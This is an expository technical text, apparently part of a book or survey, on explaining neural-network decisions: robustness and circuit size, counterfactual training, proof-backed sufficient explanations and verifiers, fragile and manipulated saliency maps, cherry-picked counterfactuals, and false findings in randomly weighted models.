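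Elimadi continued training several copies of a language model on the same billion words and word fragments, in the same order. One copy received ordinary training, while the others also had to withstand small changes to the numbers that represent each word. The test was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The ordinary copy and the most robust one were both more than 99% accurate, so any difference in their internal workings did not come from a difference in skill.

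The robust model's features were simpler. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed its activations with 2.7% less error than an autoencoder of the same size did for the ordinary model, and 26% fewer autoencoder features were active at the relevant words (1,196 compared with 1,612).

Elimadi then looked for the circuit behind the behaviour, a subset of the model's 32,491 internal connections that is enough to reproduce it. The method ranks the connections, keeps the top $k$ and gives all the others the values they would have if the two names were swapped. If $Y$ is the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness is

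$$F(k) = \frac{Y_{\text{circuit}} - Y_{\text{swapped}}}{Y_{\text{original}} - Y_{\text{swapped}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit fully recovers the original preference. This measure is close to the sufficiency measure for explanations, but it is applied to connections instead of words. The table gives the smallest tested number of connections that reached each level.

| Faithfulness | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
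|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At 70%, the model with simpler features needed the larger set of connections. At 95%, its circuit was eight times smaller. The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other robust models that passed Elimadi's checks, and in a pair trained on different text. (The tested sizes were far apart, so equal numbers do not mean that the circuits were exactly the same size.)

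Elimadi counts a set of connections as a circuit only if it recovers at least 85% of the model's behaviour, and by that definition the robust model never needed a larger circuit than the ordinary one. But people rarely have time to study a thousand connections, and when subsets of all sizes were compared, the small ones recovered more of the ordinary model's behaviour than of the robust model's. The robust model is therefore the better choice for a nearly complete account, but someone who can examine only a few hundred connections may learn more from the ordinary one.

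The comparison is careful but covers only one small model and one matched task. On a second task, choosing a later year than the one in the prompt, adversarial training made the model noticeably worse, so a smaller circuit there could simply reflect weaker ability.

### Tables instead of pictures

The manifold argument also suggests that robust training will not help when realistic data fill the input space. Robust training works by removing sensitivity to unrealistic inputs, which make up much of the input space for photographs. If the columns of a table vary independently and every combination of values is possible, there is no off-manifold sensitivity to remove, so stronger robustness can only weaken the network's response to real differences.

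Some tables do have a manifold. On the lender's form described earlier, the annual and monthly salaries always match, so realistic applications lie on a diagonal line, like the two-pixel pictures. The original network used only the annual figure. Training against small changes to both figures would favour weights of 0.5 on each, which produce the same decisions on every correct form. Both ways of "removing" a feature would then give each figure half the credit, so their results would no longer differ. But an error in the monthly figure would now affect the decision.

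Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, developed a method aimed mainly at such data. While the network trains, an algorithm searches for counterfactuals, for example the changes that would turn a refused loan application into an approved one. Apart from a term that keeps the logits from growing too large, the network minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda_{\text{div}}\big[f_{t}(x_{\text{cf}}) - f_{t}(x_{\text{real}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\ell\big(f(x_{\text{near}}), y\big).$$

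The middle term lowers the "approved" logit $f_t$ of the counterfactual $x_{\text{cf}}$ and raises that of a real approved application $x_{\text{real}}$. The network then stops classifying unrealistic counterfactuals as approved, so the search has to find ones closer to real approvals. The last term takes $x_{\text{near}}$, a point from early in the search that has barely changed from the original application, and trains the network to give it the original label. These points serve as adversarial examples and require almost no extra computation, since the search already produces them.

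Applicants cannot change some features, such as their age. The method leaves these out of the comparison with real approvals, so that the network learns to rely more on features that applicants can change. Altmeyer and colleagues proved that this works for linear classifiers when the features within each class are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance in every class.

Altmeyer and colleagues compared the method with conventional training on four tables of real data. Robustness improved on all four. On three, the counterfactuals also moved about 10% closer to real examples of the target class. On the fourth, which contains census data, this distance did not change significantly, although a second measure of realism did improve. They suggest that the search found too few valid counterfactuals to learn from because the census data has many categorical columns.

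The changes required of applicants, with age held fixed, became 66% smaller on one credit dataset but 18% larger on another. On handwritten digits, with the top and bottom rows of pixels held fixed, the required changes became 35% larger. Altmeyer and colleagues think the smaller changes found for the conventional networks were adversarial examples. In the two-pixel example, the distance to a different decision likewise rises from 0.10 to 0.42 once the network is robust. A more realistic explanation can therefore require a refused applicant to change more.

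## Explanations backed by proof

A counterfactual search reports the nearest counterfactual it found, but it may have missed a nearer one. Similarly, an explanation based on a sample of altered inputs may fail on an input outside the sample. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) mentions an explanation that fitted both a refused loan application and an approved one. Some researchers therefore want explanations that come with a mathematical proof.

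### Sufficient sets as a robustness question

Let $c(x)$ be the network's decision on an input $x$, and let $\Omega(x)$ be the region of altered inputs that the proof has to cover. A set of features $S$ is sufficient if

$$\text{for every } x' \in \Omega(x): \quad x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S \;\implies\; c(x') = c(x).$$

These explanations are also called "abductive explanations" or "sufficient reasons". The complete list of features is always sufficient, so researchers look for minimal sets, which stop being sufficient if any one feature is removed. A minimal set is not always the smallest, because a different sufficient set may have fewer features.

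A set $S$ of features is sufficient if no allowed change to the other features can alter the decision. Checking this is a robustness question limited to those other features. If $\Omega(x)$ contains every input whose features all lie within $\varepsilon$ of their original values, then $S$ is sufficient exactly when no adversarial example within $\varepsilon$ leaves $S$ unchanged. When every feature runs from 0 to 1, setting $\varepsilon$ to 1 allows all possible values. Work on these explanations usually doesn't require that a person would still give the adversarial example its original label, since no algorithm can check this. With a large $\varepsilon$, the altered input may therefore belong to another class.

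### Sets that can flip the decision

The counterpart of a sufficient set is a flip set, usually called a contrastive explanation. It is a set of features whose change can alter the decision while all other features stay the same. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* that the two kinds of set determine each other. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly those that include at least one feature from every minimal flip set and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. The same holds with sufficient sets and flip sets exchanged.

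To prove this, first suppose a set $S$ contains no feature from some flip set. All the features in that flip set are free to change, and changing them can alter the decision. If $S$ instead contains a feature from every flip set, no flip set is completely free, so the decision cannot change.

Their example is a rule with three features. It answers "yes" if

$$0 < x_1 < 2 \quad \text{and} \quad 4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3,$$

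and "no" otherwise. The input (1, 1, 1) gets a "yes". Suppose that each feature can move by up to $\varepsilon$. The easiest way to get a "no" is to lower $x_1$ and raise the other two, and the features needed depend on $\varepsilon$:

| $\varepsilon$ | Minimal flip sets | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | the empty set |
| 0.35 | $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$ | $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2\}$, $\{x_3\}$ |
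| 0.45 | $\{x_1, x_2\}$, $\{x_1, x_3\}$ | $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2, x_3\}$ |
| 0.8 | $\{x_1\}$ | $\{x_1\}$ |
| 1.5 | $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2, x_3\}$ | $\{x_1, x_2\}$, $\{x_1, x_3\}$ |
| 3 | $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2\}$, $\{x_3\}$ | $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$ |

In the row for 0.45, lowering $x_1$ to 0.55 makes the left side of the inequality 2.2, which is still more than the 2 on the right. If $x_2$ also rises to 1.45, the right side becomes 2.45 and the answer changes. Fixing $x_1$ guarantees the "yes", and so does fixing both $x_2$ and $x_3$. Both sets are minimal, although the second is twice as large as the first.

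Huang and Marques-Silva prove that a flip set at one distance is still a flip set at any larger distance, though it may no longer be minimal. They also write that the number of minimal sufficient sets never falls as the distance grows, but their own rule is a counterexample, since the number falls from three to one between distances 0.35 and 0.8.

In the first row of the table, the whole input is robust, so no feature needs to be fixed and the minimal explanation is empty. This is correct as an account of what protects the decision from small changes, but it doesn't explain why the rule answered "yes".

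### What a verifier does

An attack such as projected gradient descent can prove that a set is not sufficient by finding an altered input with a different decision. If the attack finds none, the set may still be insufficient. Proving sufficiency requires a verifier, a program that analyzes all inputs in the region at once.

A verifier usually starts by calculating a lower limit on the margin between the chosen class and its rivals. If the limit is above zero, the decision cannot change. Suppose that one free feature $t$ ranges from −1 to 1 and that the margin is

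$$1.5 - \text{ReLU}(t) - \text{ReLU}(-t),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A quick calculation treats the two units separately. Each can reach 1, so the margin might be as low as −0.5, which settles nothing. In fact the two units can never both be above zero, because one needs a positive $t$ and the other a negative one. The verifier can discover this by splitting the problem. When $t$ is at least 0, the second unit is zero and the margin is at least 0.5. When $t$ is below 0, the first unit is zero and the margin is again at least 0.5. Both cases are safe, so the proof is complete.

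Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 20 such units could require about a million. Good bounds usually make most splits unnecessary, but the worst case remains exponential, so practical verifiers have a time limit. They return a proof that the decision cannot change, an input for which it does change, or a timeout.

### Nine features, one at a time

The simplest way to find a minimal sufficient set is the deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one by one. If the verifier proves that the decision still cannot change, the feature stays free. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the algorithm fixes the feature again. One pass is enough because freeing more features later can only make the decision easier to change.

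*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) demonstrates this on a small network trained on the Wisconsin Breast Cancer Database, with nine inputs that can each change by up to 0.6. The verifier first lets only $x_1$ vary and proves that the decision stays the same. It then frees $x_2$, $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ in turn, with the same result each time. When $x_6$ can vary too, the verifier finds a counterexample, so $x_6$ is fixed again. The verifier runs out of time on $x_7$.

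After a timeout, it is unknown whether a counterexample exists, so Huang and Marques-Silva advise keeping the feature fixed. The final set is then certainly sufficient, but it may contain unnecessary features. In the nine-feature example, the verifier next proves that $x_8$ can be freed and times out again on $x_9$. The explanation therefore consists of $x_6$, $x_7$ and $x_9$, although the verifier has shown only $x_6$ to be necessary.

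De Palma and colleagues handle timeouts differently. They put $x_7$ in a separate group of unknowns and let it vary during the later tests. The verifier then searches a larger region for counterexamples and finds one for $x_8$ and another for $x_9$.

| Feature tested | Timeouts stay fixed | Timeouts vary in later tests |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ to $x_5$ | free | invariant |
| $x_6$ | fixed (counterexample) | counterfactual |
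| $x_7$ | fixed (timeout) | unknown |
| $x_8$ | free | counterfactual |
| $x_9$ | fixed (timeout) | counterfactual |

The invariant features can all vary together without changing the decision. A feature is counterfactual if the verifier found that freeing it along with the invariant and unknown features could change the decision. The explanation consists of the counterfactual and unknown features. It is still sufficient, but now has four features instead of three.

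De Palma and colleagues consider the counterfactual features more important to the decision than the unknown ones, but their example gives some reason to doubt this. The first run proved that $x_8$ can vary freely as long as $x_6$, $x_7$ and $x_9$ stay fixed, while neither run proved the same about $x_7$ with $x_6$, $x_8$ and $x_9$ fixed. On this evidence, $x_8$ is the dispensable feature. The label "counterfactual" partly reflects how easily the verifier found a counterexample once $x_7$ was free.

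The order of the tests also affects the result. In the three-feature rule with $\varepsilon$ at 0.45, an algorithm that tests $x_1$ first frees it and then has to fix both $x_2$ and $x_3$, while one that tests $x_1$ last fixes only $x_1$. On a small network for traffic signs, De Palma and colleagues found that an order based on simple changes to each pixel left an average of 737 pixels fixed, while orders based on calculated bounds left about 355. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

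Nor can an algorithm test every feature separately and then free all the harmless ones together. With $\varepsilon$ at 1.5, neither $x_2$ nor $x_3$ can flip the decision alone, but the two together can. Boumazouza and colleagues get round the problem by adding up worst cases. Let $b_i$ be an upper limit on how far class $i$ leads the chosen class $c$ on the original input, and $w_{ij}$ the most that feature $j$ could add to that lead. It is safe to free a whole group $A$ at once if

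$$\max_{i \ne c} \Big( b_i + \sum_{j \in A} w_{ij} \Big) \le 0.$$

The method needs no order and runs quickly on graphics processors. It produced the first explanations backed by proof for a ResNet on small colour photographs. Its limits are conservative, so it may keep some features fixed that could safely vary.

### Running times and explanation sizes

Huang and Marques-Silva report that earlier methods could only explain networks with a few tens of ReLU units. By restricting the distance and using an existing verifier, they explained decisions of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units. These networks have only five input features, so each explanation took five calls to the verifier, each limited to 80 minutes.

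De Palma and colleagues developed an algorithm that first tries to free features in large batches, then switches to freeing them one at a time when that stops working. If the last attack almost changed the network's decision, the next one starts from the same altered picture and varies only the newly freed pixel. On small networks, the algorithm was up to 16 times as fast as a search by batches alone.

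The table gives their average results for images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each. The two larger networks were trained to make their robustness easier to prove.

| ReLU units (approximate) | Allowed change per pixel | Pixels in the explanation | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
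| 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

(The first two rows use the standard definition and average over 100 pictures. The others use the version with unknowns and average over ten pictures and three pictures.)

Sorting the features made a large difference for the largest network. When the algorithm kept pixels fixed after their checks timed out, it took about four hours per picture and returned 452 pixels without finding a single counterexample. When it let those pixels vary, the explanation grew by only five pixels, and 207 of the 457 had a counterexample. In one picture, the pixels with counterexamples pointed to a recognisable way of turning the digit into another.

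Even so, an explanation that covers 58% of the picture is hard to read. The method is also slow, at an hour per picture, and De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are small compared with those in many real applications. They tested only image networks built from ReLU units, and expect that the method would need substantial changes to work on text.

Robust networks tend to have shorter sufficient sets. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) compared two small digit-recognition networks, allowing each pixel to change by 5%. Adversarial training reduced the average explanation for correctly classified pictures from 177 pixels to 128, and raised the share of these pictures that needed no fixed pixels from 4% to 52.3%.

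Wu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training teaches a network to concentrate on fewer, essential pixels. However, how an explanation is defined could account for much of the change. If small changes to the input affect a network less, an algorithm can let more pixels vary before the decision flips, whichever pixels the network relies on.

They also used explanation size to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. For a digit network, the AUROC was 0.93 on greyscale photographs of objects and 0.98 on those of traffic signs, better than with the maximum softmax probability. These are easy cases, because the photographs look nothing like digits. A large sufficient set means that small changes can easily alter the decision, so explanation size partly measures uncertainty about the label. The objection to detectors based on logits therefore applies to it too.

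### Guarding against inputs that never occur

A sufficient set must guarantee the prediction for every input in the region, including unrealistic ones. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that classifies small pictures as "0" or "1". Fixing a few pixels may guarantee the answer "0" for every picture of a digit. But if the remaining pixels could form part of a cat, the tree might answer "1", and the set would not be sufficient. The algorithm then has to fix more pixels to rule out pictures that the tree will never receive. Methods that remove features by inserting a baseline also use unrealistic inputs, but here a single such input that changes the answer is enough to disqualify an explanation.

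The remedy that Amir and colleagues analyse is to add an OOD detector $\pi$, which returns 1 for inputs it accepts as familiar. The guarantee then covers only those inputs:

$$\text{for every } x': \quad x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S \;\text{ and }\; \pi(x') = 1 \;\implies\; c(x') = c(x).$$

In the miniature cat-dog classifier, pointed ears alone are not sufficient for "cat", because a long muzzle can outweigh them. Suppose a detector accepts animals with fully pointed ears only if the muzzle value is below 0.6. The margin for the accepted animals is always above $3 - 4 \times 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$, so pointed ears alone become sufficient.

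The shorter explanation depends on the detector's accuracy. German shepherds have pointed ears and long muzzles, so this detector would wrongly reject many of them. The proof would still hold for the inputs the detector accepts, but it would not cover all real animals. A detector that accepted too many strange inputs would make the explanation longer than necessary. Detectors make both kinds of error, and Amir and colleagues treat theirs as an approximation of the inputs that matter.

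Even a perfect detector changes what the explanation reveals about the network. On the lender's form described earlier, the monthly salary is always a twelfth of the annual one, and the network uses only the annual figure. The annual figure is the only minimal sufficient set when the proof must cover every combination of values. When the proof covers only consistent forms, it can correctly show that the monthly figure is sufficient too, although the network never uses it.

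A simple relationship like this does not require a learned detector, because one can write it as an equation and give it to the verifier as a constraint. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) distinguishes such explicit constraints from restrictions based on a probability distribution. Explicit constraints allow absolute guarantees, while sampling from a distribution gives only probabilistic ones. However, no one can write an equation for all realistic photographs.

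### The cost of adding a detector

Amir and colleagues' main result is a proof that, under mild conditions, explaining a model together with a detector is computationally at least as hard as explaining the detector alone. A classifier that answers "yes" to one input and "no" to all others shows why. Any change to that input changes the answer, so the explanation depends only on whether the detector accepts the changed input. An algorithm that could explain every pairing of such a classifier with a detector could therefore also explain the detector alone.

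This matters most when a simple classifier has a complex detector. The table shows the effect of using a neural network as the detector for a decision tree.

| Task | Tree alone | Tree with a neural-network detector |
|---|---|---|
| Find a minimal sufficient set | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Find the smallest flip set | polynomial time | NP-complete |
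| Count the changes that flip the decision | polynomial time | #P-complete |

(The last three rows apply to a slightly more general kind of model, in which branches of the tree can rejoin.)

"Polynomial time" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows an algorithm that fast for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems whose solutions are easy to check. The hardest problems in $\Sigma_2^P$ are probably harder still. Even with a machine that instantly checked whether a given set was sufficient, finding the smallest sufficient set could take a very long search. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions that are easy to check.

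The first row is the most striking because people often choose decision trees for being easy to explain. An algorithm can quickly find a minimal sufficient set for a tree, but this advantage disappears when a neural network decides which inputs count. Linear classifiers lose it with an even simpler detector. Finding their smallest flip set takes polynomial time without a detector, but becomes NP-complete when the detector is another linear classifier.

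Adding a detector is less of a problem for deep networks, because explaining them is already hard. Amir and colleagues proved that adding one to a neural network leaves these tasks in the same complexity class. One can also combine the network and detector into a single network, so a verifier for ordinary networks could in principle handle both, though it would have more units to analyse.

These results describe the worst case. Marques-Silva argues that programs for NP-hard problems often solve very large examples in practice, so hardness alone is a poor reason to give up on proof. This is a fair point about logic solvers, but the timeouts De Palma and colleagues report show that proof is difficult in practice for networks of moderate size.

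Designers can also choose networks that are easier to explain. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies networks that add up separate functions of small groups of features. Finding the smallest sufficient set is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard for networks in general, but it is tractable for these networks when the groups are few and their overlap is limited.

### What the proof leaves open

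A proof of sufficiency holds for every input in the stated region, provided the verifier's software is correct. No sampling method offers this guarantee. But someone has to choose the region, and in the three-feature rule, the choice of region alone changed the explanation from no features to all three. A small $\varepsilon$ covers only faint noise, which may be irrelevant to a doctor who wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affected a diagnosis. A large $\varepsilon$ also includes inputs that make no sense.

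The proof also holds only around one input. Izza and Marques-Silva give the example of a single-feature classifier whose decision changes at about 0.6946. At the training example 0.7, a verifier can prove that changes smaller than about 0.0054 do not alter the decision. At the boundary itself, there is no margin of safety. Every classifier that gives more than one answer has such points if its features vary continuously, so proofs at a sample of inputs cannot certify the whole classifier. Izza and Marques-Silva dismiss local robustness claims in general, which is too strong, because the proof at 0.7 remains valid for that input. They themselves recommend using robustness tools to compute explanations.

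A wrong decision can have a valid proof. When the miniature classifier calls an aeroplane a cat, the "ears" and the absent muzzle are together sufficient for that answer, since even the greenest background leaves a margin of 2.5. The same two features guarantee the answer for the real cat. Wu and colleagues also computed verified explanations for misclassified digits, and the proofs were as valid as those for correct answers. With the ordinary network, these explanations averaged 399 pixels, more than twice as many as for correct answers, so length was some indication of an error.

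One way to shorten explanations is to build them from units larger than pixels. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) proves that a set of learned concepts is sufficient for the prediction of a network that classifies pictures by comparing them with stored examples. A list of concepts is easier to read if people understand the concepts correctly, but the proof cannot show that they do. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies similar guarantees to circuits inside a network.

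Proof can also remove the sampling error from attributions. *Verified SHAP* (2026) uses ideas from verification to compute guaranteed bounds on a network's exact SHAP values. But the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also applies to exact values, so an applicant cannot learn from even a proven SHAP value whether a slightly higher income would have helped. A verifier can instead check the effect of that change in income directly.

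## When one decision has several explanations

At a distance of 0.45, the three-feature rule has two minimal sufficient sets, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$. Each has its own proof, and both correctly explain the same "yes". Methods without proofs leave more room for disagreement. Their explanations can change when the decision does not, and some of these methods produce convincing explanations of networks that have learned nothing.

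### The same label with a different map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an explanation fragile if an imperceptible change to a picture can make the explanation very different without changing the network's label. They searched for such changes to 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly. They explained the classifications with gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces differences in activation from the output back to the input. In their examples, the highlighted area moved from the object to parts of the picture that people would consider irrelevant.

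Explanations based on training examples were fragile too. In a classifier for roses and sunflowers, a small change to a test picture altered which training pictures seemed to have influenced the answer most. Ghorbani and colleagues worry about doctors who use a heat map to decide where to take a biopsy. An altered scan could still get the correct diagnosis, "malignant", but produce a heat map that leads the doctor to biopsy the wrong place.

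Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can also choose what the new explanation map looks like. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its map closely matched that of a cat photograph. They altered another picture so that its map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six explanation methods on 100 photographs each, and the network's label never changed. Its outputs as a whole typically changed by only about a thousandth. Three other network designs gave comparable results.

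### A level score with a changing slope

A curve with one input shows how this can happen. Suppose that changing the brightness $t$ of one pixel moves the score along

$$s(t) = 1.8 + 0.01 \sin(200t),$$

with the angle in radians. The slope is then $2\cos(200t)$.

| Brightness | Score | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | +2 |
| 0.0079 | 1.81 | 0 |
| 0.0157 | 1.80 | −2 |

The score stays between 1.79 and 1.81, but a brightness change of 0.0157, about four steps out of 255, reverses the slope. The ripples are very low but also very narrow, so their sides are steep. If a second pixel has a constant slope of 0.5, the first pixel accounts for 80% of the gradient map at $t = 0$ and for none of it after two brightness steps.

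In a picture with thousands of pixels, the inputs with the same score form a surface. The gradient is perpendicular to that surface, so its direction can change quickly only where the surface bends sharply. Dombrowski and colleagues proved this for networks with smooth units. If $n(x)$ is the gradient scaled to a length of 1, and $x$ and $x'$ are nearby inputs with the same score, then

$$\|n(x) - n(x')\| \le \lambda\, d(x, x').$$

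Here $\lambda$ is the maximum curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, and $d$ is the shortest distance between the inputs along the surface. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is unbounded.

Their remedy is to round off the kinks while calculating the explanation. It replaces each ReLU with the smooth function $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$, and a smaller $\beta$ gives a rounder curve and a lower limit on the curvature. Lowering $\beta$ recovered the original maps from manipulated pictures. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needed 10 to 50 runs of the network instead of one. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but Dombrowski and colleagues found this much harder. (Adversarial training, which also tends to produce smoother gradients, changes the network itself.)

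### Whether the method or the network is at fault

In the example with ripples, the gradient is correct at every point, so the unstable map accurately describes an uneven network. Averaging the slope over random brightness changes of about 0.1 gives a value very close to zero. This average is stable and useful for judging the effect of large changes, but it is wrong about small ones. The rounded version of a network has a similar limitation, because its gradient describes a slightly different network from the one that made the decision.

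The owner of a network can also manipulate its explanations by changing the network instead of the picture. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem that fixing a function's values on the data manifold still allows any slopes in directions that leave the manifold. For example, the two-pixel networks with weights (5, −3) and (1, 1) agree on every realistic picture but have very different gradients. A lender could use this freedom to train a network that makes the same decisions on real applicants but has a more innocent-looking map, and that map would still show the trained network's correct gradient.

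Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that stability tests should not count a network's weaknesses against the explanation method. The usual tests compare explanations for inputs that look alike, but the network may process those inputs very differently. In one example, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel caused the network to misclassify about half of the noisy copies. If noise changes how the network interprets an input, the explanation should change too.

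They therefore count $\tilde x$ as similar to $x$ only if the network also gives both nearly the same logit for the predicted class $y$:

$$|f_y(x) - f_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho.$$

Their measure is the average distance between the explanation of $x$ and the explanations of such inputs. They produce these inputs with an image generator trained on about 1,500 copies of the one picture. Training takes 46 seconds for a small photograph and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

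They compared well-trained and poorly trained networks on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and chest X-rays. On each dataset, their measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both networks. On the photographs, an older measure ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network (83.9% accurate) but fourth for the poorly trained one (56.9%).

The manipulated dog picture still counts as a failure under the new definition, because it looks like the original and gets almost the same outputs. But such pictures probably have little effect on the measure, which averages over generated images instead of searching for the worst one. It therefore tests everyday stability reasonably well but is a poor test of resistance to manipulation.

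Two inputs can also get the same score for different reasons. In the miniature classifier, the cat photograph has a margin of 1.8, mostly because of its pointed ears. An animal with values of 0.6 for ears and 0 for muzzle and greenery has the same margin, but mostly because it has no muzzle. The SHAP attributions for ears, muzzle and greenery rightly differ, at 1.50, 1.00 and 0.05 for the cat and 0.30, 2.00 and 0.25 for the other animal. The limit $\rho$ is meant to keep such different inputs out of the comparison, so the result depends on how strictly the tester applies it.

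Stability alone doesn't make an explanation method useful, since a method that returned the same map for every picture would be perfectly stable. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method they tested but had the lowest fidelity, which they measured by whether the attributions of removed pixels predicted the drop in score. Integrated gradients was less stable but had higher fidelity. They suggest there may be a trade-off between stability and fidelity.

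### Networks that decide by concepts

Designers can link a decision to its explanation by making the network calculate the decision from the explanation. A concept bottleneck model first estimates how strongly each concept on a list, such as "curved beak", is present in a picture. It then predicts the class from those estimates alone.

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, tested a network of this kind with 312 concepts on photographs of 15 bird species. The network identified 72.2% of the birds correctly, but changing the concept values by an average straight-line distance of 0.46 was enough to change the predicted species. Switching one concept fully from absent to present is a distance of 1. A reader could therefore see almost the same list of concepts next to two different answers, the reverse of the dog that kept its label but got a cat's map.

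Sridhar also added a training term that rewards distance from the decision boundaries. This raised the required change to 14.3, with an accuracy of 70.2%. A stronger version raised it to about 4,250, but accuracy fell to 61.6%. (The abstract pairs the figure of over 4,200 with an accuracy loss of at most 2.2%, which does not match the detailed results.)

These larger figures are hard to understand as distances. Concept values lie between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 values can be at most about 17.7 apart. But if two correctly identified birds of different species were each 14.3 from the nearest boundary, they would have to be at least 28.6 apart. The result for the ordinary network is easier to interpret, although it comes from a single small test.

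### Choosing among true counterfactuals

A single input can also have several explanations without anyone altering it. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000, whose loan application a model refuses. Five changed versions of her application would succeed, including these three:

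| Changes | Number of changes | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, male | **2** | 1.044 |
| Income €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | **1.025** |
| Income €35,000, male, age 32 | 3 | 1.470 |

Each row is a true statement about the model. But if the lender's rule is to report the explanation with the fewest changes, the lender must report the first row, which shows that gender affects the decision. Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as reporting any explanation other than the one ranked first by the rule in force, including its tie-breaking method.

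The lender can look at the results first and then choose a reporting rule that keeps it from being caught. If it announces that it always reports the version at the smallest scaled distance, the second row comes first and gender disappears from the explanation. The announcement would look reasonable because distance is a standard criterion.

Hinns and colleagues then examined what an auditor could detect. They used a collection of decision trees trained on census data and a random search for counterfactuals, and secretly avoided explanations that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. When the stated rule was to minimise distance, an auditor who reran the search could see that some reported explanations were not the closest available. When the rule was to minimise the number of changes, the first ten cases all appeared to follow it, and the auditor found eight violations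 only after checking 100 cases.

Deliberate selection is even harder to detect without the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of searches, in which one search could change any feature and the other could change only non-sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted search needed fewer changes on average, because the method stops at the first success instead of looking for the best one. Ordinary random variation can therefore hide deliberate selection. Hinns and colleagues recommend standard procedures and reproducible searches instead of relying on detection afterwards.

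This is good advice, but the definition works only with the right rule. An applicant who wants to know what to do next gains little from learning that a man would need less income, so leaving gender out of the rule could be honest and helpful. The same omission would be a serious fault in a report on discrimination. An auditor with access to the model can bypass the lender's choice by changing only the recorded gender in many applications and checking whether the decisions change.

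### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

Even a misleading selection of counterfactuals consists of true statements about the model, whereas other explanation methods can describe a mechanism that does not exist.

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Some parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had made very many comparisons without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, and that correcting for chance will solve only part of it.

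The paper's demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with random weights instead of trained ones, to process 300 sentences from film reviews. Each layer's activity was summarised by its main directions of variation, which were then tested for correlation with whether a review was positive or negative. Several correlations were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A probe, a small classifier trained on a layer's activations, also predicted the label better than chance.

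Chance explains the correlations. Anyone who makes 200 comparisons at the 5% level should expect about ten false findings, and the paper deliberately left out the standard correction for multiple comparisons. The probe succeeds because random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so "awful" and "wonderful" still produce different activations. The probe correctly shows that the activations contain information about the review's tone, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network computed the tone.

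*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance or on too little data | Uncorrected correlations |
| Misspecification | No explanation of the permitted kind fits well | A straight line fitted to a strongly curved function |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits that reproduce the same behaviour |
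| Mismatched claim | The measurement does not support the conclusion | A probe's success taken as proof of computation |

More data and the usual statistical corrections reduce estimation error, but they do not help with non-identifiability, because every explanation in question already fits the evidence. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems.

The paper also counts the manipulated heat maps as a case of non-identifiability, which is less convincing. A smooth network has exactly one gradient at each input, and that gradient changes between the original dog image and the altered one. The evidence instead leaves open the conclusions people draw from the map, such as that the network recognised the dog by its head.

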